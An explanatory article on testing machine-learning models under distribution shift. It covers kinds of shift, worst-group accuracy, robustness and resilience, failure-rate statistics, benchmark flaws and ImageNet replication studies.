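# Testing machine-learning models for failure outside their training data, from design to deployment

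## Distribution shift, robustness and resilience explained

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules are learned from examples instead of written by a programmer. A model trained on a few hundred thousand labelled photographs, for instance, can usually label new ones. Developers judge a model mostly by its average accuracy, which is the share of test examples it gets right. Many models that score very well on this measure still fail when conditions change, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or snow falls on a road where it rarely snows. Researchers call such a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a *distribution shift*. Engineers and academics have developed several ways to look for the failures that these shifts cause, and some researchers argue that studying those failures deserves more effort than raising average accuracy.

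### What a held-out test set measures

Training starts from a collection of examples, each an input x (a photograph, say) with its correct answer y. A loss function puts a number on how wrong the model's answer is. The training procedure then adjusts the model, f, to make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers would like to minimise a model's average error over every case that could arise. Nobody has that data, so they minimise the average error over the collected sample instead, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains.

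A model could do well on this measure by memorising the sample. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Testing on a random split of the data catches memorisation but little else, because the split sends every peculiarity of the collection into both halves. If all the training photographs came from one camera in one dry summer, so did all the test photographs, and a bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of how the model does with that camera in that summer. Data from the same source and conditions as the training data is called *in-distribution*, and data from a different source or different conditions is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Ben Braiek and Khomh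 (2024) state in *Machine Learning Robustness* that success on in-distribution data gives no guidance about success on OOD data. They still regard in-distribution success as necessary, since a model that fails on familiar data will most likely fail on unfamiliar data too.

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional machine learning theory assumes a single distribution that never changes, and the algorithms built on it break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably will in real applications.

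Even a modest drop in performance from distribution shift can matter. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its results on 2008–2010 patients. A larger test set from 2008–2010 would not have revealed this decline.

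### Four kinds of shift

Write P(X, Y) for how often each combination of input X and answer Y turns up. A distribution shift is then any case where

P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use

That covers a lot of ground, so it helps to ask which part has moved.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes, while P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the input, does not. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of chairs and bikes and then has to recognise them in paintings. The paintings look unlike anything in the training set, but a painted chair should still be labelled a chair. Ben Braiek and Khomh give another example, traffic signs under heavy snow.

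Class frequencies can also change, which is called *label shift*. Suppose a screening model catches 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, half of the people the model flags have it. In a general screening programme where one person in a hundred has the disease, only one in twelve of those flagged has it, even though sick people look the same in both settings. Accuracy is 90% in both, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

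Third, the relation between input and answer can change (*concept shift*). A model that estimates house prices from address and floor area will become less accurate even if nobody builds or demolishes anything, because the same house sells for a different price ten years later. P(Y | X) has changed, so training on more of the old data won't help.

The mix of groups in the data can also change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data as a weighted sum of groups, each with its own distribution. In use, the same groups appear with different weights. For example, if a camera system is trained mostly on summer images and then runs through a northern winter, night looks the same as before but makes up more of the images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmarks for real-world shifts, reports on a model that classifies land use from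 satellite images. After training on a mixture of regions, the model classified 55.3% of images correctly in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Its overall score therefore depends on the share of African images in the test set.

Groups matter especially when the training data contains a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the answer there but not elsewhere. Waterbirds, one of the twelve datasets in Yang and colleagues' comparison, shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird's habitat. The largest combination of bird type and background makes up 73% of the 4,795 training images, while the smallest has 56 images. On data with that mix, a model could misclassify the entire smallest group and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

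Real shifts rarely fit just one of these categories. When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The remaining patients may have been sicker (changed inputs), or the same vital signs may have pointed to a different illness (a changed relation). Both may well be true, and alert counts can't distinguish between them.

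All of these shifts can happen without an attacker. Researchers treat deliberate attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, as a separate problem with its own methods.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Divide a test set into k groups. The accuracy of each group, a, is the number of right answers in it divided by the number of examples in it. If w is the share of the test set that each group makes up, then

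average accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

worst-group accuracy = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

The weights in the first formula let large groups dominate the result, so a method can have high average accuracy but low accuracy on minority groups, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) points out.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two models recognise objects in camera images. Model A is slightly better than Model B by day but much worse at night.

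| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by day | 98% | 97% |
| Accuracy at night | 60% | 80% |
| Average with 5% night images | 96.1% | 96.15% |
| Average with 40% night images | 82.8% | 90.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |

With 5% night images, the two averages differ by 0.05 points, or five images in a test set of ten thousand. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so headline accuracy (the average on a test set that resembles the training data) gives a team no reliable basis for choosing between the models. If night images made up less than about 4.8% of the test set, model A would lead. With 40% night images and no change to either model, model B leads by 7.4 points.

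Worst-group accuracy separates the two whatever the mix of groups. Yang and colleagues note that doing well under every possible mix is equivalent to doing well on the worst group. Average accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all the weight is on that group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the average accuracy under the least favourable mix.

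Worst-group accuracy only covers groups that somebody has defined. If nobody labelled the foggy images, the table won't show the model's accuracy in fog. Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of a thousand test images has only fifty, and a measured accuracy of 60% on fifty images could easily reflect a true accuracy of 50% or 70%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that expected worst-group accuracy also drops as the number of groups grows, partly for purely statistical reasons, and suggests looking at the few worst groups instead of the single worst. Another option is to average accuracy across groups with equal weight, which gives model A 79% and model B 88.5%. In the experiments of *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), this balanced score tended to rise and fall with worst-group accuracy.

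Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share in the case where it is lowest.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, trace failures to either a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness. *Reliability* is how rarely a model fails under the conditions its developers built it for. *Robustness* is how well its performance holds up when conditions change.

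The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If a model trained on daytime images still misreads one daytime image in ten, it needs to fit daytime images better, perhaps through cleaner labels or more daytime data. If it does well by day but fails at night, it could be trained on night images, or its operators could be told to switch it off at dusk.

Whether a failure counts as poor reliability or a lack of robustness depends on the system's *operating domain* (engineers call it the "operational design domain"), the written list of conditions in which it should work. Model A's 60% is poor reliability if the list includes night, but a lack of robustness if the list stops at dusk. In the second case, someone should also ask why the system was running at night. Sometimes the list itself is at fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that developers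 of conventional airborne software treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements.

Official definitions are close to these. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, defines reliability as performing as required for a given time under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". These definitions leave open which circumstances count and what "as required" means. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from a Georgetown University research centre, raises this complaint. Ben Braiek and Khomh address it by calling a model robust if a specified set of changes to its input does not push performance below a specified tolerance, so any claim of robustness must state both the changes and the tolerance.

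A single robustness score would have hidden most of the findings of a Stanford project summarised in the CSET article. The project evaluated more than 500 image models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, and the ability to flag data unlike anything in training. Almost every change to the training procedure improved one measure and left the others about the same. The main exception was pre-training, in which a model first trains on a broad, loosely related task. It improved the measures of robustness but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

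Robustness can still be summarised in a single score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. (The paper uses "reliability" as the umbrella term and counts robustness as one part of it, so the vocabulary is not settled.) With day as the normal condition and night as the altered one, model A scores 0.61 and model B 0.82. A model that is right half the time both by day and at night would score a perfect 1, so the ratio needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy.

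*Resilience* is how well the whole system limits harm and recovers after a part has failed. Suppose a bank's fraud model loses its feed of customers' recent payments. Even a robust model would then be missing part of its input. A resilient system has a *fallback* for when its normal output is unreliable, such as stopping, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler model that never used the missing feed. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) argues for the simpler model because its performance is predictable. It doesn't depend on the lost data, so the team knows in advance how well it will perform, whereas nobody can predict how far the main model's performance will drop. The paper also notes that robustness researchers have mostly tested models and paid less attention to the systems around them.

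### Testing from the design stage

Before training a model, a team that tests from the design stage writes down the conditions the model will face, the ways it is likely to fail, and the performance targets it must meet. Aircraft engineers already work in roughly this way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. They borrow an older engineering routine, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team asks how a system could fail, what would cause each failure, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent it or limit the damage. For a model, a *failure mode* is a describable kind of input or condition on which it repeatedly fails.

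For the camera models, the conditions might be day and night, in dry weather and rain. A likely failure mode is glare from headlights on a wet road. To check for it, the team would run a *stress test*, which uses data picked or altered to expose one weakness. The pass marks might be 95% by day and 75% at night. The night mark is a *robustness target*, a level of performance, set before testing, that the model must reach under named changed conditions. Model A fails it and model B passes, regardless of the share of night images in the test set.

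Doing this early helps because night images take time and money to collect, and a team that first considers night after training has too few of them to train or test on. Teams that set the pass mark late also tend to set it just below the finished model's score.

No list of shifts will be complete. Ben Braiek and Khomh accept that natural shifts often come as a surprise, and they recommend artificially distorting the data to stand in for the unforeseen ones. The method in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses each failure to refine the requirements and the assumptions about where the model will operate. Requiring too much robustness is also a risk. The National Academies warn that a single model fitted to withstand changes in distribution may be so conservative that it performs poorly. Model B gives up one point by day to gain twenty at night, which is worthwhile if the cameras run at night,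 but model A is the better choice if they run only at noon.

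## The proposal to study failures instead of raising average accuracy

In most machine-learning research, researchers train a model, score it on a shared test set and report the average, without first listing the conditions to test and the pass marks. Rostamzadeh, Hutchinson and Prabhakaran (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that this habit discourages people from looking for other failures, especially *corner cases*, which are rare or extreme inputs where a mistake could do serious harm.

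Their criticism also applies to much of the research on robustness. A team that replaces its daytime test images with night images learns something new, but it is still measuring average accuracy on a fixed set of images. If one night image in five thousand shows a person lying in the road, a model could miss every such person and lose only 0.02 percentage points of night accuracy.

### The comparison with software testing

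Software engineers test a program by looking for inputs that make it fail, and seldom ask what share of typical inputs it handles correctly. Suppose a program calculates postage from a parcel's weight. A tester will try a weight of zero, a negative weight, and a weight exactly on the boundary between two price bands, though hardly any customer will enter these. A wrong price at the boundary is a bug even though most parcels weigh something else. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point to decades of such work, in which testers put a system under stress instead of only checking its average behaviour.

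The comparison is limited because the postage tester knows where the boundaries are. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of automatic braking. With conventional software, a designer decides beforehand how the car should respond to each radar and speed reading, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. Nobody makes such decisions for a learned model, so testers have to guess where its weak spots are. A learned model is also harder to repair, because retraining it on its failures may change its answers to any input, while a programmer can often correct one line of code without affecting the rest of the program.

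### Six assumptions behind an accuracy score

The same researchers and two colleagues then surveyed evaluation practice in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, published between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 used any other data, so 142 had no out-of-distribution result. Error bars appeared in 26, and few papers analysed the model's mistakes or showed examples of them. These practices may have changed since 2021.

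A developer who takes such a score as proof that a model suits an application is, on their account, making six assumptions. A camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians can illustrate them:

1. Only the direct consequences of using the model matter. Whether the people in the training photographs consented, or the workers who labelled them got fair pay, doesn't count.
2. The model's surroundings boil down to an input and a correct answer. Drivers who trust the warnings and stop watching the road drop out of the picture.
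3. Once the model has answered, the input no longer matters. A missed pedestrian is one error, whether that person was on the pavement or crossing the road.
4. Evaluators can put every harm on one numerical scale and average it across people.
5. All errors are equally bad, so a missed pedestrian weighs the same as a false alarm.
6. Accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

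Distribution shift undermines only the last of these assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that some robustness tests address shift directly but not the other five assumptions. The assumption that all errors matter equally can fail even when the data never changes. Andrew Ng's *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a letter to machine-learning practitioners, gives the example of a search engine. Users may forgive a mediocre result for "apple pie recipe", but someone who types "youtube" wants one particular site and will lose trust in a search engine that misses it.

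Hutchinson and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations. Developers should write down the assumptions behind an evaluation and, when they can't avoid an assumption, add another kind of evidence, even if it is only a few comments from people the model affects. They also prefer precision and recall (the share of real cases that a model finds) measured at several decision thresholds to a single summary score.

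### The error rates that safety engineers accept

It is hard to judge how serious a model's failures are without some idea of what other engineers tolerate. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment sort functions into *safety integrity levels*, which are roughly tolerable failure rates, stricter where a failure would do more harm. Lohn gives approximate figures:

| Failures per hour | Aircraft | Cars | General standard (IEC 61508) |
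|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | | |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | | D | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | B | B, C | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | | A | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | D | | |

Level A is the strictest for aircraft and the most lenient for cars. For cars, an airbag that inflates for no reason falls under level D, and the loss of both rear lights under level A. Car engineers pick the level by combining how bad the injuries could be, how often the situation comes up and how easily a driver could keep control. For equipment that runs only occasionally, the general standard counts failures per use, from one in ten at level 1 to one in ten thousand at level 4.

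Lohn compares these rates with results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to rank image classifiers. In 2020 the best classifiers put the right label first for somewhat under 90% of images, and among their top five guesses for somewhat under 100%. Even by the top-five measure, they failed more than once in a hundred uses, so they met only the lowest per-use level.

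Continuous use requires far higher accuracy, even on data like the training data. A camera system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the most lenient rate in the table, it could misread at most one image in 36 million, an accuracy of about 0.99999997. Classifiers have improved since 2020, but one that misread one image in a thousand would still make 36 mistakes an hour, 36,000 times the allowed rate.

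The comparison is harsh because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. Lohn accepts that the levels apply to whole functions, and that engineers can build a dependable system from less dependable parts. Two level-B car components can together meet level D if they fail independently, though two models trained on the same photographs probably would not fail independently. A person can sometimes take over, or an operator can keep the vehicles in dry, sunny places. Some standards bodies decline to assign a failure probability to software at all. The table is therefore best read as a rough guide to the size of the gap.

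Lohn's other main finding, a more encouraging one, was that accuracy mostly fell gradually as images were degraded. Engineers often call these models brittle, meaning that they work well up to some limit and then collapse. To test this, Lohn took a thousand ImageNet photographs, degraded them in ten ways (blur, noise, darkening and so on) at ten strengths each, and ran five classifiers on the results. The shape of the decline varied. Hiding a given fraction of the image with many small patches reduced every model's accuracy more than hiding it with one large patch. Two of the models performed comparatively well under changes in brightness, and two others under noise.

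Speech recognition showed a similar pattern. The Deep Speech 2 system got 3.1% of words wrong on read newspaper text, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On real noisy recordings, it got 21.6% wrong and the humans got 11.8% wrong. Its accuracy fell more than theirs, but it still got most words right.

However, a smooth curve for a thousand images is an average. It would look just as smooth even if the model's answer for each photograph changed suddenly from right to wrong, at a different strength of blur. The result is therefore encouraging about typical performance under mild shift but provides little information about corner cases. Lohn suggests extending the safety levels to cover shift. Certifiers would sort conditions by their distance from the training data, from near to very far, estimate how often each occurs, and set a required failure rate for each.

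### What a clean run of tests proves

A required failure rate is only useful if somebody can check it. Suppose a model fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is very small for some value of p, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. Taking 5% as the cut-off:

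(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or more, all n tests would pass at most one time in twenty.

To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, a team therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show a rate below one in ten million, it needs 30 million, and a person checking each answer for ten seconds would take nine and a half years without a break. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4,700 tests for the easier target. The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system meets the strictest aircraft level would take three billion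 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, so nobody could do it by testing alone. Some researchers try to estimate very rare failures by extrapolating from more common ones.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled, because p is the failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a camera model passes 3,000 daytime tests. Its daytime failure rate is then probably below 0.1%, but its nighttime failure rate could be anything from zero to 100%. If 5% of its use is at night and it always fails then, its overall failure rate is at least 5%, fifty times the bound.

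Mixing in night images helps less than one might expect. If they make up 5% of the 3,000 tests, there are 150 of them, and a run with no failures only puts the night failure rate below 2%. The tests can also easily fail to be independent, since 3,000 consecutive video frames of one street are closer to a single test than to 3,000. A team that retrains its model on the failures it found can't rerun the same tests and claim the bound, because those failures are now in the training data.

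### The case for shared benchmarks

These figures also show why someone might be sceptical of failure hunting. A *benchmark* is a shared dataset with an agreed score, on which researchers rank their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarking as the dominant way of evaluating machine-learning models, with a new method counted as an advance largely because it beats the previous best score. A shared score at least makes progress comparable. If one team finds twelve failures in its model and another finds thirty in a different model, the second model may be worse, or the second team may have looked harder.

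Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks but still defends them. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next, but the ranking of models has been surprisingly stable across image datasets, and researchers needed a reliable ranking to know which ideas to build on. Hardt is less confident about language models. They train on huge amounts of web text, so one may rank higher just because its training data included more material like the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the top models.

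Lists of failures have no natural end. Ten yes-or-no conditions (night, rain, a dirty lens) give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million, each of which would need 3,000 clean tests to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. Adding hard cases to the test as people find them does not always help either. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes work that includes a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds. Software testers also have an endless supply of cases, but they stop once they have covered the written requirements and the most dangerous cases. A team with a written operating domain and a ranking of harms could do the same, so a stopping rule seems enough to answer the objection.

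Raising a model's average accuracy may also reduce its failures. If its overall error rate is e, a group that makes up a share w of the test set can have an error rate of at most e/w. A model with 95% accuracy could therefore fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the test set, while one with 99% accuracy could fail on at most a fifth of them. But the 99% model could still fail on every member of a group that makes up 1%, and the e/w limit doesn't apply to groups missing from the test set. Accuracy on new data also often rises in step with accuracy on familiar data.

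Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model with perfect accuracy would have no failures left to study, but current models are well short of that on realistic tasks. Even at the same accuracy, one model may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, so its users can work around them, while another fails on different tasks each time.

Their own data partly supports both sides. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months up to mid-2026, as *agents* that carried out tasks such as web research and customer service. Accuracy improved much more than a combined score for consistency, robustness and knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong. That score barely moved on the web-research tasks. Yet the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules in the customer-service tasks, and recent models stated their confidence more accurately. The study used only two sets of tasks, one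 of them with just 26 tasks, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

### When robustness costs more than it saves

Even a real weakness may not be worth fixing. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case for deliberate attacks only. Models that resist attack are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

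z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs but fails on every attack, and 1% of its inputs are attacks, it makes 595 errors in 10,000 inputs (495 on the 9,900 ordinary ones and 100 on the attacks). A robust model with 94.05% accuracy across all inputs makes the same number of errors. Robustness is therefore worth a loss of at most 0.95 points of accuracy, and less once the cost of training is included. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should prioritize accuracy and deal with attacks by other means, such as changes to the system around the model.

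The argument doesn't transfer directly to natural shifts, because many companies can reasonably expect few attacks, while a camera that runs around the clock will have to work in the dark. Natural shifts are easier in one respect, because, as Lohn notes, snow doesn't adapt to defeat a classifier. Developers can still use the same method and weigh the loss of everyday accuracy against the frequency and severity of the failures prevented.

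### How benchmarks themselves fail

The defence of benchmarks holds only if they measure what people think they measure. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) drew on 107 papers that examined evaluations across machine learning, and sorted the problems into two groups. These problems are failures of the benchmark, whatever the quality of the model.

Problems of *internal validity* arise within a single benchmark and can make even its ranking of models wrong. Researchers may compute the same measure differently. BLEU, a common score for machine translation, can vary by 1.8 points with its settings, while the gap between first and second place on one leaderboard was 0.14. Test sets can contain errors. A tenth of the test images in one popular collection had duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates cut models' performance by up to 14%. Comparisons can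 be unfair, as in recommender systems, where a carefully tuned older method beat all the newer ones. Researchers also reuse the same test sets for years, but studies of several popular benchmarks and more than 100 competitions found little or none of the expected advantage for models that happen to suit those particular examples.

*External validity* concerns whether progress on a benchmark carries over to anything else. The score may not match what people want, as when human judges rank translations differently from BLEU. The data may contain a spurious correlation. In one set of questions about pictures, a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a…" and be right 87% of the time without looking at the picture. The data may also leave out groups of people, or cover a narrower range of conditions than the model will meet. Liao and colleagues also list comparisons with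 human performance as a problem, because they are often weaker evidence about the wider task than they appear. In a separate sample of 103 papers, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

Such problems persist. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit that checked language-model cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure and found 34 instances out of a possible 120.

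Errors in a benchmark can also hide model failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, observe that researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90–95%, assuming that bad questions account for the remaining errors. They checked samples from fifteen such benchmarks and removed or corrected the faulty questions. Faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks, but real errors remained. On most of the cleaned tests, no model from January 2025 or earlier answered every question correctly. In one clear failure mode, several models that were asked which of two events came second named the first more than 85% of the time.

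The search for failures on a cleaned benchmark has a natural end point, a score of 100%, which partly answers the complaint that the search never ends. But the cleaned sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has only 274 questions, so by the rule of three even a perfect score would only put the failure rate on such problems below about 1.1%.

Recent proposals from benchmark builders use ideas from both sides. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives benchmark makers a checklist that includes analysing common failure modes and checking whether they reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) treats each flaw in a benchmark as a risk to people who use its score to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes keeping the contest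 but replacing the fixed test set with procedures that organisers can repeat with fresh data.

### Which parts of the dispute are empirical

Some of the disagreement comes from people using tests for different purposes. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a model is better than an alternative and testing whether it is good enough. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, and the stable rankings Hardt describes are good evidence that benchmarks have shown this, at least for images. A hospital or a car maker also needs to know how often the model will fail under its own conditions, which a ranking doesn't show.

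Measurements can address several of the remaining disagreements. Researchers can check whether models with higher average accuracy also do better when conditions change, and whether models with equal scores fail on different inputs. They can fix the failures found in one search and see whether a second, independent search finds fewer. Operators can record how often unusual conditions occur.

Someone still has to judge how bad each failure is. In the break-even calculation of Raff and colleagues, it is worth giving up at most 0.95 points of accuracy if a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much harm, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Data on past losses can inform the ratio of harms when the harm is financial, but somebody has to decide what the ratio should be when the harm is an injury.

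## ImageNet: does a higher score carry over to new images?

ImageNet is where researchers have most thoroughly tested whether models with higher average accuracy also do better when conditions change. The standard version has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "payphone", and another 50,000 photographs for testing. By 2019, research groups had been competing on the same test photographs for almost ten years. The results on new images are the strongest evidence for simply working on accuracy.

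### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its *selection frequency*, and the researchers matched the original's mix of selection frequencies in each class.

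Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. An obvious suspicion is that years of competition had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set. In that case, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

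Each point gained on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The result was similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, where each point gained came with 1.69 points on the new test set. Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same number of points.

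They think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. To check how much the choice of images matters, they made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

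All three contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest.

The matching may have made the new images harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure an image's selection frequency exactly. If seven of ten workers pick an image, perhaps only 60% of all workers would. A pool with many hard images will contain many whose measured frequency is too high by chance, and matching on measured frequencies will include some of them. If this happened, the 11-point drop would be a poor estimate of how much accuracy would fall on a faithful copy of ImageNet. It would not explain away the straight line, which also appeared on the two easier test sets.

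### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues then tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. They scored each model on familiar and shifted data and fitted a line through the results. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

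| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

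This finding is called *accuracy on the line*. Training for longer, changing a model's size or adding more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it. For the satellite images, the score on shifted data was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, so the pattern can hold for worst-group accuracy too.

The lines are straightest on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. A straight line in raw percentages can predict impossible scores. The ImageNet formula above, for example, would give a model with 15% accuracy a score of −3.6% on the new images. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the *probit transform*, written Φ⁻¹, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

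Suppose a shift lowers every model's probit score by 0.5. A model with 84.1% accuracy then falls to 69.1%, a loss of 15 points, while one with 97.7% falls to 93.3%, a loss of 4.4 points. The ImageNet results also suggest that better models lose fewer points. But the first model's error rate roughly doubles, from 15.9% to 30.9%, while the second's nearly triples, from 2.3% to 6.7%. The better model's results on familiar data would therefore be more misleading to someone planning for a fixed number of failures.

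Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could come about. Give each image a difficulty t and each model a skill s, and suppose that the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, the model's accuracy on the whole set is

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(d² + 1))

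The probit transform inverts Φ and leaves (s − m)/√(d² + 1), which is linear in skill, s. A second test set has its own m and d, but its probit score is also linear in s, so plotting one probit score against the other gives a straight line.

Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Its main assumption is that one number sums up a model's skill, so all models find the same images hard. It would not describe two models with equal scores but different weaknesses.

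### Where the line breaks

Some of the data in the same experiments also did not fit the pattern. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer, the shifted data comes from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with about 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A team choosing among these models by their accuracy on the familiar hospitals could not have told which would do well at the new one.

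Random noise weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images and on the noisy ones, and R² fell to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues changed the noise so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this. In a simplified setting, they prove that the relationship stays linear if the shift is unrelated to anything the models have learned, and show that it may not if the shift changes how the data's features vary together.

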